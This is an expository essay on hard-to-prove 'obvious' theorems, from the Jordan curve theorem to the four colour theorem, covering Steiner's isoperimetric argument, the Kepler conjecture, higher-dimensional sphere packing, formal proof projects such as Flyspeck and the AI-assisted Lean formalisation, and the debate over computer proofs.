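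The evidence about errors in the most important results is indirect. Weatherall and Wolfson know of no central and widely credited result in which an error took more than a century of active research to find. They acknowledge that an error could stay in the literature permanently if interest moves elsewhere before anyone finds it. Formalisation is a stricter test, and Avigad reports that it sometimes uncovers minor errors and omissions that the formalisers have to fix. But people have mostly formalised textbook material and famous theorems, which many readers had already examined. The typical journal article has had far fewer readers, and its error rate could be much higher.

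## Why it is hard to prove that a closed loop has an inside

In 1887 the French mathematician Camille Jordan published a proof that a closed loop in the plane has an inside and an outside. Hardly anyone doubted the conclusion, but for decades mathematicians usually said, without good reason, that he had failed to prove it. The theorem is hard to prove because the mathematical definition of a loop covers far more than the loops people can draw.

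### What the theorem states

A continuous curve is the path of a point that moves without jumping. Formally, it is a function f that assigns a point of the plane to each number t from 0 to 1, where a small enough change in t moves f(t) by as little as we like. The curve is closed if f(0) = f(1), and simple if no other pair of values of t gives the same point. Mathematicians call a simple closed curve a Jordan curve.

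The Jordan curve theorem states that a Jordan curve divides the rest of the plane into exactly two regions. A path can join two points without touching the curve if and only if they are in the same region. One region, the inside, fits within some circle, while the outside extends without limit. Both regions come arbitrarily close to every point on the curve.

A figure of eight is closed but not simple, and it divides the plane into three regions. A loop round the tube of a ring doughnut is both simple and closed, yet cutting along it leaves the surface in one piece. So a proof has to use both the fact that the curve never meets itself and some property of the plane that the doughnut's surface lacks.

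### The proof for polygons

Suppose the curve is a polygon. Choose a direction not parallel to any edge, and draw a ray in that direction from each point off the polygon. Count how many times each ray crosses the polygon. If a ray passes through a corner, count one crossing when the two edges there lie on opposite sides of the ray, and none when they lie on the same side.

For example, the polygon with corners (0, 0), (2, 6), (4, 2), (6, 6) and (8, 0) looks like a crown with two points. None of its edges is vertical, so the rays can go straight up.

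| Starting point | What the ray meets | Count | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | A sloping edge at height 4 | 1 | Inside |
| (4, 1) | The corner (4, 2), with one edge on each side | 1 | Inside |
| (4, 4) | Nothing | 0 | Outside, in the notch |
| (3, −1) | The base, then a sloping edge at height 4 | 2 | Outside |
| (0, −1) | The corner (0, 0), with both edges to the right | 0 | Outside |

When the starting point moves without touching the polygon, the count can change only as the ray sweeps over a corner. At a corner like (4, 2), a crossing with one edge replaces a crossing with the next. At a corner like (0, 0), two crossings appear or vanish together. Either way, the count doesn't switch between odd and even. But it changes by one when the point steps across an edge, so some points have odd counts and others have even counts. No path that avoids the polygon can join an odd point to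 an even one, so the polygon divides the plane into at least two regions.

A polygon divides the plane into at most two regions. From any point off the polygon, you can walk up to it and follow it round, keeping just clear of it, until you reach an edge chosen in advance. You will arrive on one of the two sides of that edge, so there can be no third region. Hales remarks that nobody doubts this argument, since every mathematician knows how to walk without running into walls.

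### Curves that nobody can draw

The curves people draw with a pencil are mostly smooth, meaning they have no corners, according to a Quanta Magazine (2020) article on a related problem. A Jordan curve has to be continuous but not smooth, and the polygon proof does not work for some curves that meet this definition.

A ray may cross the curve infinitely often. The graph of y = x sin(1/x), with y = 0 at x = 0, is continuous, but it crosses the horizontal axis at 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on. A Jordan curve can contain the part of this graph near x = 0, and the number of times a ray along the axis crosses the curve is then neither odd nor even. Tilting the ray slightly would solve the problem in this case.

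The Koch snowflake is harder. To construct it, we start with an equilateral triangle, replace the middle third of each edge with two sides of a smaller triangle pointing outwards, and repeat this for every new edge. Each round multiplies the length by 4/3, so after twenty rounds the outline is more than 300 times as long as the original. The limit is a Jordan curve of infinite length with no tangent at any point. The polygon proof relied on stepping across a straight edge, and the snowflake has no straight edges.

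In 1903 William Osgood constructed a Jordan curve with positive area. A version of his idea starts with a square of area 1. The first round removes a cross-shaped strip, which leaves four smaller squares, one in each corner. The second round removes a cross from each of those, and the process continues without end. The crosses are narrow enough to remove a total area of 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. These areas add up to 1/2, so the points that are never removed also have area 1/2.

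A path through the squares enters the large square at the bottom left corner, visits the bottom left, top left, top right and bottom right squares in turn, and leaves at the bottom right corner. Short straight lines connect each square to the next across the gaps. Within each small square the path follows the same pattern, turned or reflected so that the ends meet. In the limit the path passes through every surviving point, but it never meets itself, because gaps separate the squares it visits at different times. A line below the large square joins the two ends and closes the loop. Some vertical lines meet this curve in a set of points with positive total length, so the crossings on those lines cannot be counted.

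People who find the theorem obvious are usually picturing curves for which the polygon proof nearly works. A narrower definition of "curve" would exclude cases mathematicians need. For example, if c is small but not zero, repeatedly applying the formula z² + c keeps some complex starting values within a bounded area and sends others off to infinity. The boundary between these two groups is a Jordan curve of infinite length.

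Approximating a wild curve by polygons, each of which has an inside, is not enough to prove that the curve has one, because the insides might shrink to nothing as the polygons approach the curve. For example, a rectangle 1 unit long and 1/n wide has an inside for every n, but as n grows it approaches a line segment, which has none. A segment traced there and back is not a simple curve, because it retraces itself, so the proof has to use simplicity to rule out such a collapse. Helge Tverberg, who published an elementary proof in 1980, identified this as the difficulty.

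### Thomassen's proof

Carsten Thomassen's 1992 proof, which Hales outlines, avoids the collapse by using a children's puzzle. The puzzle, which has no solution, is to join each of three houses to each of three utility plants by paths that never cross. Graph theorists call this network of nine paths K3,3.

Suppose first that every path consists of finitely many straight pieces. Six of the paths form a polygon that passes through houses and plants alternately, and the other three are diagonals joining opposite corners. The polygon has only an inside and an outside, so at least two of the diagonals lie in the same region, say the inside. One of them, together with the part of the polygon between its ends, encloses a smaller area. The other starts at a corner on that part and ends at a corner beyond it, so it must leave the smaller area. It can't cross the polygon, so it must cross the first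 diagonal. A similar argument works if both diagonals are outside.

There is still no solution if the paths can be any continuous curves. Suppose there were one. We could cut out a small disc around each house and each plant and redraw the paths inside it as straight lines. Outside the discs, any two paths stay at least some positive distance apart, so we could replace each path with finitely many straight pieces that stay close enough to it to avoid the others. This would give a solution made of straight pieces, which does not exist.

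Take any Jordan curve C, and suppose that it has no inside, so all the points off it form a single region. Let p₁ be a point of C as far left as possible and p₂ a point as far right as possible. C forms two routes from p₁ to p₂, and a vertical line between these points must meet both. A segment of that line runs from a point q₁ on one route to a point q₂ on the other without touching C in between. Mark a point a on this segment. Then draw a detour from p₁ to p₂ that goes round the whole of C, and mark a point b on the detour.

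By assumption, some path leads from a to b without touching C. If it meets the segment or the detour, we can shorten it by moving a or b. Let p₁, p₂ and a be houses, and q₁, q₂ and b plants. The curve C joins p₁ and p₂ to q₁ and q₂, which makes four paths. The segment joins a to q₁ and q₂, the detour joins b to p₁ and p₂, and the last path joins a to b. Together these paths would solve the puzzle, which has no solution, so the assumption is false and C divides the plane into at least two regions.

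Suppose instead that C divides the plane into three or more regions. Put a house in each of three regions and choose three separate short stretches of C. If every region touches every stretch, we can draw paths from each house to all three stretches without leaving its region, so paths from different houses never meet. Three paths arrive at each stretch. Put a plant where the middle one arrives and extend the other two along C to reach it, which again solves the puzzle.

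It remains to show that every region touches every stretch of C. Removing one stretch leaves an arc, a curve with two loose ends. If an arc cannot divide the plane, some path leads from one region to another without meeting the arc, and that path has to go through the missing stretch. Hales considers the claim that an arc cannot divide the plane perhaps the most important technical point in the proof. Given two points off the arc, he builds a polygon around the arc, tight enough to leave both points outside. By the polygon theorem, a path outside the polygon then joins them. If the arc curls round and almost closes, the polygon must be very tight to avoid blocking the narrow gap.

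### The reputation of Jordan's proof

Bernard Bolzano, a Bohemian mathematician of the early nineteenth century, was the first to state the claim precisely and to see that it needed a proof. Jordan published a proof in 1887. In 1905 Oswald Veblen published his own and complained that Jordan had assumed the theorem for polygons and left out later details. Veblen thought the theorem was an important step towards "a perfectly rigorous mathematics". Later writers generally credited him with the first correct proof.

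Thomas Hales read Jordan's proof in the 2000s and found nothing objectionable in it. He wrote to several people who had criticised it, and each admitted having no direct knowledge of an error. Hales pointed out that the polygon case is an easy exercise and that Jordan hardly used it. Michael Reeken considered the proof essentially correct but unsatisfactory in its details.

Veblen was therefore right that something was missing, but mathematicians disagree about whether a competent reader can supply it. Later critics apparently repeated his verdict without checking it. Mathematicians in the seminars that relied on Voevodsky's lemma made the opposite mistake, trusting a flawed proof largely because they hadn't checked it either.

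### The formal proof

Hales completed a formal proof in the proof assistant HOL Light in January 2005, after months of intensive work. It has 138 definitions, 1,381 lemmas and more than 44,000 proof steps in 59,000 lines of code. The steps expand into about 20 million elementary inferences.

A rival group had started formalising the theorem in 1991 with another proof assistant, Mizar. Mizar's designer, Andrzej Trybulec, recalled that formalising the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result of advanced analysis, had taken about three days. But by 1999 the Jordan project had covered only polygons with horizontal and vertical edges, and it was not finished until September 2005. Georges Gonthier, who formalised the four colour theorem, called the Jordan curve theorem a black hole that mathematicians fall into when they formalise proofs.

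Much of the work went into proving obvious steps. Walking round a polygon is hard to define in a way a computer can check, so Hales used polygons drawn along the lines of graph paper and moved a token from square to square beside them. The lemmas include "A horizontal edge is not equal to a vertical edge" and "Each square has four corners". At a corner or straight join, the token has only three possible moves, up to symmetry. Justifying the words "up to symmetry" took nearly a hundred lemmas, about 6% of the whole proof, because Hales had to show that turning or reflecting the plane preserves every notion he had defined. He later regretted using symmetry and sketched a different argument that counts the four squares around a corner.

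The formal statement is that for every simple closed curve C, there are two non-empty, connected, open sets A and B that do not overlap each other or C, and that together with C make up the plane. The full theorem also includes two claims that anyone citing the formal proof for it has to add. The first is that one of the two sets is bounded, which is easy to prove. The curve fits inside some circle, and everything beyond the circle is connected, so it lies entirely in A or entirely in B, and the other set lies within the circle. The second is that every point of C borders both sets, which takes more work and follows from the lemma about arcs.

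### Nearby claims that fail

Three regions can all share the same boundary, though it may seem obvious that they could do so only at isolated points. An example credited to the Japanese mathematician Takeo Wada starts with an island in the sea that has two lakes. A canal dug inland from the sea brings seawater within a kilometre of all the remaining dry land. A canal from the first lake then brings its water within half a kilometre of all the land still dry, and a canal from the second lake does the same at a third of a kilometre. The digging continues in turn, with the distances shrinking towards zero and the three waters never meeting. Every point that stays dry forever borders the sea and both lakes. These points do not form a Jordan curve, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the claim that C makes at most two regions needs its own argument.

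In a stronger version of the theorem, due to Arthur Schoenflies, a continuous and reversible stretching of the whole plane can turn any Jordan curve into a circle, and its two regions into the inside and outside of that circle. This holds even for Osgood's curve, since such a stretching need not preserve area.

In three dimensions, the counterpart of a Jordan curve is a continuous image of a sphere that never meets itself. In 1911 Henri Lebesgue and L. E. J. Brouwer extended the separation theorem to these surfaces, proving that each has an inside and an outside. But James Alexander found a surface that shows the counterpart of Schoenflies's theorem is false.

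Alexander's horned sphere starts as a ball with two horns that curve towards each other. Before the tips meet, each splits into a pair of smaller horns, and the two pairs hook round each other without touching. This repeats at every new pair of tips. The horns shrink towards points, and the limiting surface is still a continuous image of a sphere that never meets itself. Suppose a loop of string is tied round the base of one horn. After any finite number of steps, the string could still slip off through the gaps between the tips. In the limit there are no gaps, so it can't come off. Any loop outside a round ball can be shrunk to a point without touching the ball, so no stretching of space can turn the horned sphere into a round one.

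Alexander also proved that the Schoenflies claim holds in space for surfaces made of finitely many flat faces. Someone who imagined only such surfaces would have had as much reason to believe the general claim as someone who pictured polygons in the plane, yet the general claim is true in the plane and false in space.

### Squares on a loop

In 1911 Otto Toeplitz conjectured that every Jordan curve passes through the four corners of some square (Matschke, 2014, *A survey on the Square Peg Problem*). A simple argument proves this for an oval. In each direction, the oval has an inscribed rhombus with one diagonal pointing that way. As the direction turns gradually through a right angle, the rhombus changes until it is the original one again, with its diagonals exchanged. If the diagonal in the chosen direction was the longer one at the start, it is the shorter one at the end, so somewhere in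 between the two are equal. A rhombus with equal diagonals is a square. The argument requires the rhombus to change continuously, which is not guaranteed for more complicated curves.

Symmetry can help to find a square with its corners on a curve, even when the curve is very rough. The Koch snowflake looks the same after half a turn about its centre. A copy rotated by a quarter turn must meet the original, because both have the same greatest and least distances from the centre, so the copy cannot lie entirely inside or entirely outside the original. If they meet at P, then P and the point Q that the rotation carried to P are both on the original snowflake. By the half-turn symmetry, so are the points opposite P and Q across the centre, and these four points are the corners of a square.

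Every Jordan curve passes through the four corners of some rectangle. Herbert Vaughan found a proof of this that *Jordan curves inscribe a positive measure of rectangles* (2026) calls a "proof from the book". He plotted each unordered pair of points on the curve as a point in space, directly above the pair's midpoint and at a height equal to the distance between the two points. The pairs form a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist, whose edge lies along the curve. If no two pairs gave the same point, the strip and the inside of the curve would together form a closed surface, called the projective plane, that does not pass through itself. Topologists have proved that this is impossible in three dimensions. Two pairs must therefore share a midpoint and a distance, so they are the diagonals of a rectangle. The proof does not determine the angle between the diagonals, so the rectangle need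 not be a square.

Lev Schnirelmann settled the square problem for differentiable curves, which have a tangent at every point. His result does not extend easily to rough curves. If we approximate a rough curve by smooth ones and find a square on each, the squares may shrink to a single point in the limit. The proof of the Jordan theorem had to rule out a similar collapse for the insides of the polygons, but nobody has found a general way to rule it out for the squares.

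Tomohiro Asano and Yuichi Ike recently showed that every Jordan curve of finite length has inscribed rectangles of every shape. A preprint by Li and Pan (2026), *Rectangular Pegs on Jordan Curves of Finite p-Variation*, extends this to many curves of infinite length. It proves the result for every Jordan curve that has finite p-variation for some p below 2. To define p-variation, we choose finitely many points in order along the curve, raise the distance between each point and the next to the power p, and add the results. The curve has finite p-variation if these sums stay below some fixed bound however the points are chosen.

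The Koch snowflake qualifies. After n rounds it has 3 × 4ⁿ edges, each 1/3ⁿ as long as an original edge. The sum grows without limit for p = 1 but not for p = 1.3, because 3 to the power 1.3 is more than 4. The curve of positive area described above does not qualify. Its path enters and leaves each small square at corners one side length apart, so for p = 2 the sum is the total area of the squares, which never falls below 1/2. For any smaller p, it grows without limit as the squares shrink.

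Terence Tao argued that methods which assume some smoothness do not carry over well to very rough curves, and he proposed a series of related conjectures as a possible route to the full problem. *A Proof of the Area Vanishing Square Peg Conjecture* (Valerio, 2026) proves the strongest of them, which concerns four loops round a cylinder and a square with one corner on each. Naseri Sadr also proved it recently by a different method. This conjecture implies all the others in Tao's paper except Toeplitz's own, which Valerio still described as open in October 2026.

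*Plane separating continua inscribe rectangles* (2026) observes that a curve for which the problem is unsolved must be badly behaved and is difficult even to define explicitly. Drawing more loops and finding squares on them therefore adds no evidence for the conjecture, because mathematicians have already proved it for every loop a person can draw.

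## Best shapes, densest packings and map colouring

Most people will accept after a few minutes' thought that a circle encloses more area than any other loop of the same length, that nobody can pack oranges more tightly than a grocer stacks them, and that four colours are enough for any map. All three claims are true, but each was hard to prove for a different reason. A famous argument about the circle had a gap that is easy to miss. The proof about oranges needed more computation than its referees could check. A short proof about maps was widely accepted but wrong.

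### The circle and the missing maximum

A loop of length 12 encloses an area of 9 if it is a square, about 10.4 if it is a regular hexagon and about 11.5 if it is a circle. The isoperimetric theorem states that a loop of length L encloses an area of at most L²/(4π), and that only a circle encloses that much. Around 1838 the Swiss geometer Jakob Steiner gave several arguments for the theorem. In each, he showed how to change any other shape so that it encloses more area with the same length.

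One of them starts with any shape that is not a circle. If the shape has a dent, draw a straight line across the dent and reflect that part of the boundary in the line. The boundary keeps its length and the area grows. If there are no dents, choose two points A and B that divide the boundary into equal lengths. If the line AB divides the area unequally, replace the smaller part with a mirror image of the larger, and the area grows again.

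Suppose the halves have equal areas. At least one of them is not a semicircle, so it has a boundary point P at which the angle APB is not a right angle. The parts of this half outside the triangle APB can be treated as rigid pieces attached to AP and PB, with a hinge at P. Turning the hinge until the angle is 90 degrees keeps the areas of the rigid pieces the same but enlarges the triangle, because a triangle with two sides of fixed length has the largest area when those sides meet at a right angle. Reflecting the new half in the new line AB gives a shape with the original perimeter and more area.

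Steiner showed that no shape other than the circle can be best and concluded that the circle is, but this follows only if a best shape exists. The German mathematician Oskar Perron parodied the reasoning with a "proof" that 1 is the largest whole number. Squaring any whole number above 1 gives a larger one, so no number except 1 can be the largest, and therefore 1 is. Only the last step is wrong, because it assumes that there is a largest whole number.

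Some geometrical problems have no best answer. Suppose a path between two towns must start at right angles to the straight line between them. Any such path can be made shorter by turning towards the destination sooner, so there is no shortest one. In 1851 Bernhard Riemann assumed that a certain minimum existed, and in 1870 Karl Weierstrass found a counterexample to one version of the principle Riemann had used.

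Weierstrass also gave the first complete proof of the isoperimetric theorem, in lectures in the 1870s, using the calculus of variations. A more elementary proof begins with all polygons that have perimeter L and at most n sides, where n is a fixed even number. If one corner stays at a fixed point, no other corner can be further than L away, so the coordinates of the corners lie within fixed limits. Because the area also changes continuously with these coordinates, a standard theorem guarantees that it reaches a maximum. The theorem does not apply to the whole numbers, because they have no upper limit.

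A best polygon therefore exists, and Steiner's methods can identify it. Its sides are equal, since otherwise moving one corner would increase the area without changing the perimeter. By the hinge argument, all its corners lie on a circle, so it is regular. A regular polygon with n sides and perimeter L has area L²/(4n tan(π/n)), which is less than L²/4π because the tangent of a small angle is larger than the angle. Polygons with their corners on a curve of length L have perimeters of at most L, and their areas can come as close as we like to the curve's area, so no curve of length L encloses more area than the circle. No other shape can equal the circle's area either, because Steiner's methods could then produce a shape with the same perimeter and a larger area than the circle, which we have just shown is impossible.

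### Why the grocer's stack is hard to beat

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted, in a booklet about snowflakes, that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement can be divided into identical cubes, with a ball centred at each corner and at the middle of each face. If the balls have radius 1, they touch along the face diagonals, so each diagonal is 4 units long and the cube has volume 16√2. The cube contains an eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball, which makes four balls with a total volume of 16π/3. The density is therefore π/√18, or about 0.7405.

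The corresponding problem in the plane has a short solution. Each disc is given a cell containing all the points closer to its centre than to any other disc's centre. The smallest possible cell is a regular hexagon, and regular hexagons fit together to fill the plane, so every disc can have a cell of the smallest possible size at once. That arrangement must be the densest packing.

In three dimensions, the smallest cell is a regular dodecahedron. It forms around a ball that touches twelve others arranged like the corners of an icosahedron. The ball fills about 75.5% of this cell, while each ball in the grocer's stack fills 74.05% of its cell. But regular dodecahedra do not fill space, so some of the surrounding cells must be larger. A proof has to show that the space lost in those cells always cancels the gain.

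In 1953 László Fejes Tóth proposed sharing volume between neighbouring cells, so that the best average around each ball would match the grocer's stack. Only finitely many balls can be near a given one, so this would make the problem finite. However, *Dense sphere packings* (2015), a review of Hales's book on the subject, explains that a bound around every ball is a stronger claim than Kepler's. Removing a few balls from an infinite packing changes the density near them but not the overall density. Nobody could know in advance that a suitable local bound existed.

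Hales and his student Sam Ferguson found one and announced a proof in 1998. They divided space with a complicated mixture of the cells described above and tetrahedra with corners at the balls' centres. Christian Marchal found a simpler division in 2007, and Hales used it to rewrite the proof.

In the rewritten version, each ball near a central one gets a score. A ball that touches the central one scores 1, and the score falls steadily to 0 as the distance between the centres increases from 2 to 2.52. The main claim is that the scores around any ball add up to at most 12. In the grocer's stack, each ball touches twelve others and the next nearest are too far away to score, so the total is 12. The claim, together with estimates of the cells' volumes, implies Kepler's conjecture.

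No ball scores more than 1, so a counterexample would need at least thirteen balls in range. Hales showed that it was enough to consider thirteen, fourteen or fifteen. He represented each possible arrangement as a network on a sphere, with a point for each ball and a line joining two points if their balls are close together. A computer search listed every network that met the conditions for a counterexample. The list had over 5,000 networks in 1998 and 18,762 in the later version.

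The next step was to show that no real arrangement of balls could produce any of these networks. The distances and angles have to satisfy many nonlinear inequalities, which are hard to solve, so Hales replaced them with weaker linear ones. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Write y for x² and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4. Then x + y is at least 6, so it cannot be at most 3. Since the weaker inequalities have no solution, the original ones have none either. Where the weaker inequalities did have a solution, the program split the problem into cases and tried again. In all, there were 43,078 linear problems.

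The proof also uses nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities that a computer checks over whole ranges of values. For example, to prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2, a program can calculate with intervals. Over this range, x is at least 1 and arctan x is at most 1.11, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.11. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove the inequality. But if the program splits the range at 1.5, the difference is at least 1 − 0.99 in the first half and 1.5 − 1.11 in the second. Both bounds are positive, so two calculations prove the inequality for infinitely many values of x. The inequalities in Hales's proof have up to six variables, and simple splitting would take far too long, so the programs used sharper estimates.

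### What the referees could certify

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof, whose text ran to hundreds of pages. According to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), Hales's programs came to more than 50,000 lines, and Ferguson had repeated many of the calculations with 137,000 lines of his own.

The referees worked through the proof in seminars for several years. The specific claims they tested were essentially correct, and they became strongly convinced that the approach worked. But they could not check every step reliably, partly because the many inequalities followed no pattern that would let a reader check them together. László's son Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the referees, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. They were exhausted and gave up checking it, and the proof appeared in 2005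 and 2006 without full certification.

Their doubts were reasonable. Wu-Yi Hsiang had claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to parts of it. While preparing a more detailed text, Hales and his colleagues also found a gap in his own argument's proof of its most technical estimate, and they published a repair.

### What Flyspeck added

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof. The project finished in August 2014, after about twenty work-years, with roughly half a million lines of code. The main part of the proof takes about five hours to check on a laptop, but the nonlinear inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours because HOL Light has to justify every arithmetic operation by logical rules.

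The formal statement is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres. The word "density" doesn't appear, but dividing by r³ gives a bound on the density of π/√18 plus an error of c/r, which shrinks to zero as the sphere grows. The statement leaves room for other packings as dense as the grocer's stack, and there are infinitely many, because each new layer of balls can go into either of two sets of hollows.

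Formalising the proof uncovered hundreds of small errors. It also exposed a bug in the program that listed the networks, although the original calculation had never used the faulty part. Hales and colleagues formalised the rewritten proof, so they do not claim to have shown that the 1998 text or its programs were free of errors. The formal proof makes the theorem much more secure, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the argument the referees read was correct.

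The team verified the list of networks in Isabelle and almost everything else in the formal proof in HOL Light. They translated the statement about the list into HOL Light by hand and used it there as an assumption. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, calls this the weakest link in the project. The translation involved no mathematical reasoning, so a reader can compare the two versions of the statement without following the rest of the proof.

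### Eight and twenty-four dimensions

Mathematicians also study packings in more than three dimensions, where a point is a list of coordinates and a ball is the set of points within a fixed distance of its centre. The proofs for dimensions 8 and 24 are much shorter than the proof for dimension 3, although it might seem that the problem should get harder with each dimension.

The densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions has its centres at the points of the E8 lattice. These are the points whose eight coordinates add up to an even number and are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers. The closest centres are √2 apart, and the balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%.

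In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found a way to set an upper limit on the density of every packing without examining how balls fit around a neighbour. Their method uses a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves. If the packing is scaled so that the centres are at least 1 apart, f must be zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more from the origin, and f̂ must never be negative.

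The reasoning is simplest when the centres form a lattice, with D centres per unit of volume. By the Poisson summation theorem, the sum of f over all the centres equals D times the sum of f̂ over a related lattice. Every centre except the origin is at least 1 away, so the first sum is at most f(0). f̂ is never negative, so the second sum is at least f̂(0). Therefore D is at most f(0)/f̂(0), provided f̂(0) is positive. Multiplying by the volume of a ball of radius ½ gives a limit on the density. Cohn and Elkies proved that the same limit holds for all packings.

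The difficulty is to find a function for which the limit equals the density of a known packing. For E8, both f and f̂ have to be zero at every distance that occurs between different points of the lattice. Numerical searches had come very close to such functions. In dimension 24, the best known packing uses the Leech lattice, and Cohn and Kumar proved in *Optimality and uniqueness of the Leech lattice among lattices* that no packing could be more than 1 + 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰ times as dense. That difference is too small to matter when packing real objects, but the proof did not rule out a slightly denser packing.

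In 2016, in a paper about 25 pages long, Maryna Viazovska constructed the exact function for dimension 8 from modular forms, which are highly symmetrical functions used mainly in number theory. Within days, she and four colleagues had solved dimension 24 in a similar way. The method cannot settle dimension 3, because no suitable function brings the limit down to 0.7405 there. In March 2026, Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* described the problem as unsolved in every dimension except 1, 2, 3, 8 and 24.

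Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began formalising the eight-dimensional proof in Lean in March 2024. Their team wrote a detailed plan and about 20,000 lines of code. In February 2026 an AI system called Gauss, made by Math, Inc., completed the formalisation in five days. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that this increased the code to 80,000 lines, which a later revision reduced to 60,000. Gauss then formalised the proof for dimension 24 in two weeks, working from the published paper.

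These projects had a different purpose from Flyspeck. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) writes that Viazovska's result was "never in doubt", so the formalisation alone is close to worthless. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use. It was dismayed to learn that the company had been finishing the proof in secret. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss's code was often repetitive and included separate proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. They were still investigating how closely the code followed the intended argument.

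### Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions with a common border have different colours. Each region must be in one piece, and regions that meet only at a point may have the same colour. In 1879 the English lawyer and mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that contains most of the ideas in the modern one.

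It is enough to consider maps in which three borders meet at every junction, because a small extra region can cover any junction where more than three meet. By Euler's formula, the number of junctions minus the number of borders plus the number of regions is 2, counting the area around the map as a region. So in a map with F regions, the average number of sides per region is 6 − 12/F. This is less than six, so some region has at most five sides.

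Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. If we shrink a region R with at most five sides to a point, the remaining map has fewer regions, so four colours are enough for it. When we put R back, we can give it the fourth colour if its neighbours use only three.

Suppose instead that R has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. The red neighbour belongs to a chain of all the regions that can be reached from it through red and green regions alone. If this chain does not include the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbour green, so R can be red. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it forms a ring with R that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, by the Jordan curve theorem. Swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain of blue and yellow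 regions then turns that neighbour yellow, so R can be blue.

The hard case is a region R with five neighbours that use all four colours. In order around R, let the neighbours be A (blue), B (red), C (blue), D (green) and E (yellow). If no red–green chain joins B to D, or no red–yellow chain joins B to E, one exchange frees red for R. Otherwise both chains exist, and each forms a ring with R. The first ring separates C from A and E, so Kempe exchanged the colours in C's blue–yellow chain, making C yellow. The second separates A from C and D, so he exchanged the colours in A's blue–green chain, making A green. This left no blue neighbours, so R could be coloured blue.

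Each exchange is safe by itself, but making both may not be. The two rings can cross at a red region, and the first exchange may then turn a yellow region in the second ring blue, which opens a gap. A's blue–green chain can now run through the gap to D, and the second exchange turns D blue. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 regions on which Kempe's method fails in this way. The map needs only four colours, so it refuted Kempe's proof but did not disprove the theorem. Heawood also showed that Kempe's argument proves that five colours are enough, because one exchange is then always sufficient.

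### Unavoidable sets and the computer proof

Kempe had used an unavoidable set, a list of arrangements of regions such that every map contains at least one. His list was single regions with at most five sides. He tried to show that each arrangement was reducible, meaning it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. He succeeded for regions with up to four sides but not for those with five. Later mathematicians therefore replaced the five-sided region with larger groups of regions.

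A method called discharging shows that such a list is unavoidable. Give each region a charge of 6 minus its number of sides. By Euler's formula, the charges add up to 12. In a smallest map that needs five colours, every region has at least five sides, so only five-sided regions have positive charge. In 1904 Paul Wernicke proved that at least one five-sided region borders a region with five or six sides.

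Suppose that no five-sided region borders a five-sided or six-sided one, and let each five-sided region give a fifth of its charge to each neighbour. The five-sided regions now have no charge, and neither do the six-sided ones. A region with k sides, where k is at least 7, started with 6 − k. At most half its neighbours can have five sides, because no two five-sided regions are adjacent, so it received at most k/10. Its charge is still negative. The total charge is therefore at most 0, which is a contradiction, because moving charge between regions leaves the total at 12.

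Checking that a group is reducible means considering every way of colouring the ring of regions around it. In 1913 George Birkhoff studied a diamond of four five-sided regions surrounded by a ring of six. There are 31 ways to colour the ring, apart from renaming the colours. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond directly, and Kempe's exchanges turn each of the other 15 into a colouring that does. For a ring of fourteen regions, there are 199,291 colourings to check.

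Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof in 1976, with programming help from John Koch. They found an unavoidable set of nearly 2,000 groups, with rings of up to fourteen regions, and computers took more than a thousand hours to show that the groups were reducible. They worked out the discharging part largely by hand, and its hundreds of pages were also hard to check. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the set to 633 groups. Their program has fewer than 3,000 lines, according to Hales and colleagues, so it is far easier to inspect than the programs for the Kepler conjecture.

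Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq in 2005. It covers the discharging argument and proves that the programs which check reducibility are correct, so readers no longer have to trust those programs. He represented maps by permutations, or rearrangements of a finite set, instead of by curves in the plane. This let him avoid much of the difficult topology and gave Hales the idea of doing the same in Flyspeck.

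### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken had not given a proof in the traditional sense. He thought a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it works. Nobody could do this with the reducibility calculations, so he concluded that accepting the theorem meant accepting the result of a computer experiment and changing what counts as a proof.

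Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian mathematician called Simon, who solves so many problems that people begin to accept his word as proof. But nobody can inspect Simon's reasoning, whereas anyone can study the published method behind the four colour programs or write another program to repeat the calculation. When Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture, Robert Connelly suggested in American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing* that checking it might be more like replicating an experiment than reading line by line. That supports Tymoczko's description of computer proofs as experimental, but a replicated calculation is still better evidence than Simon's word.

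Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko that surveyability determines whether people can check a proof, not whether it is one. In his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but did not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that ordinary proofs have always relied on some trust in calculation. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper, for example, trusts that they copied the digits correctly.

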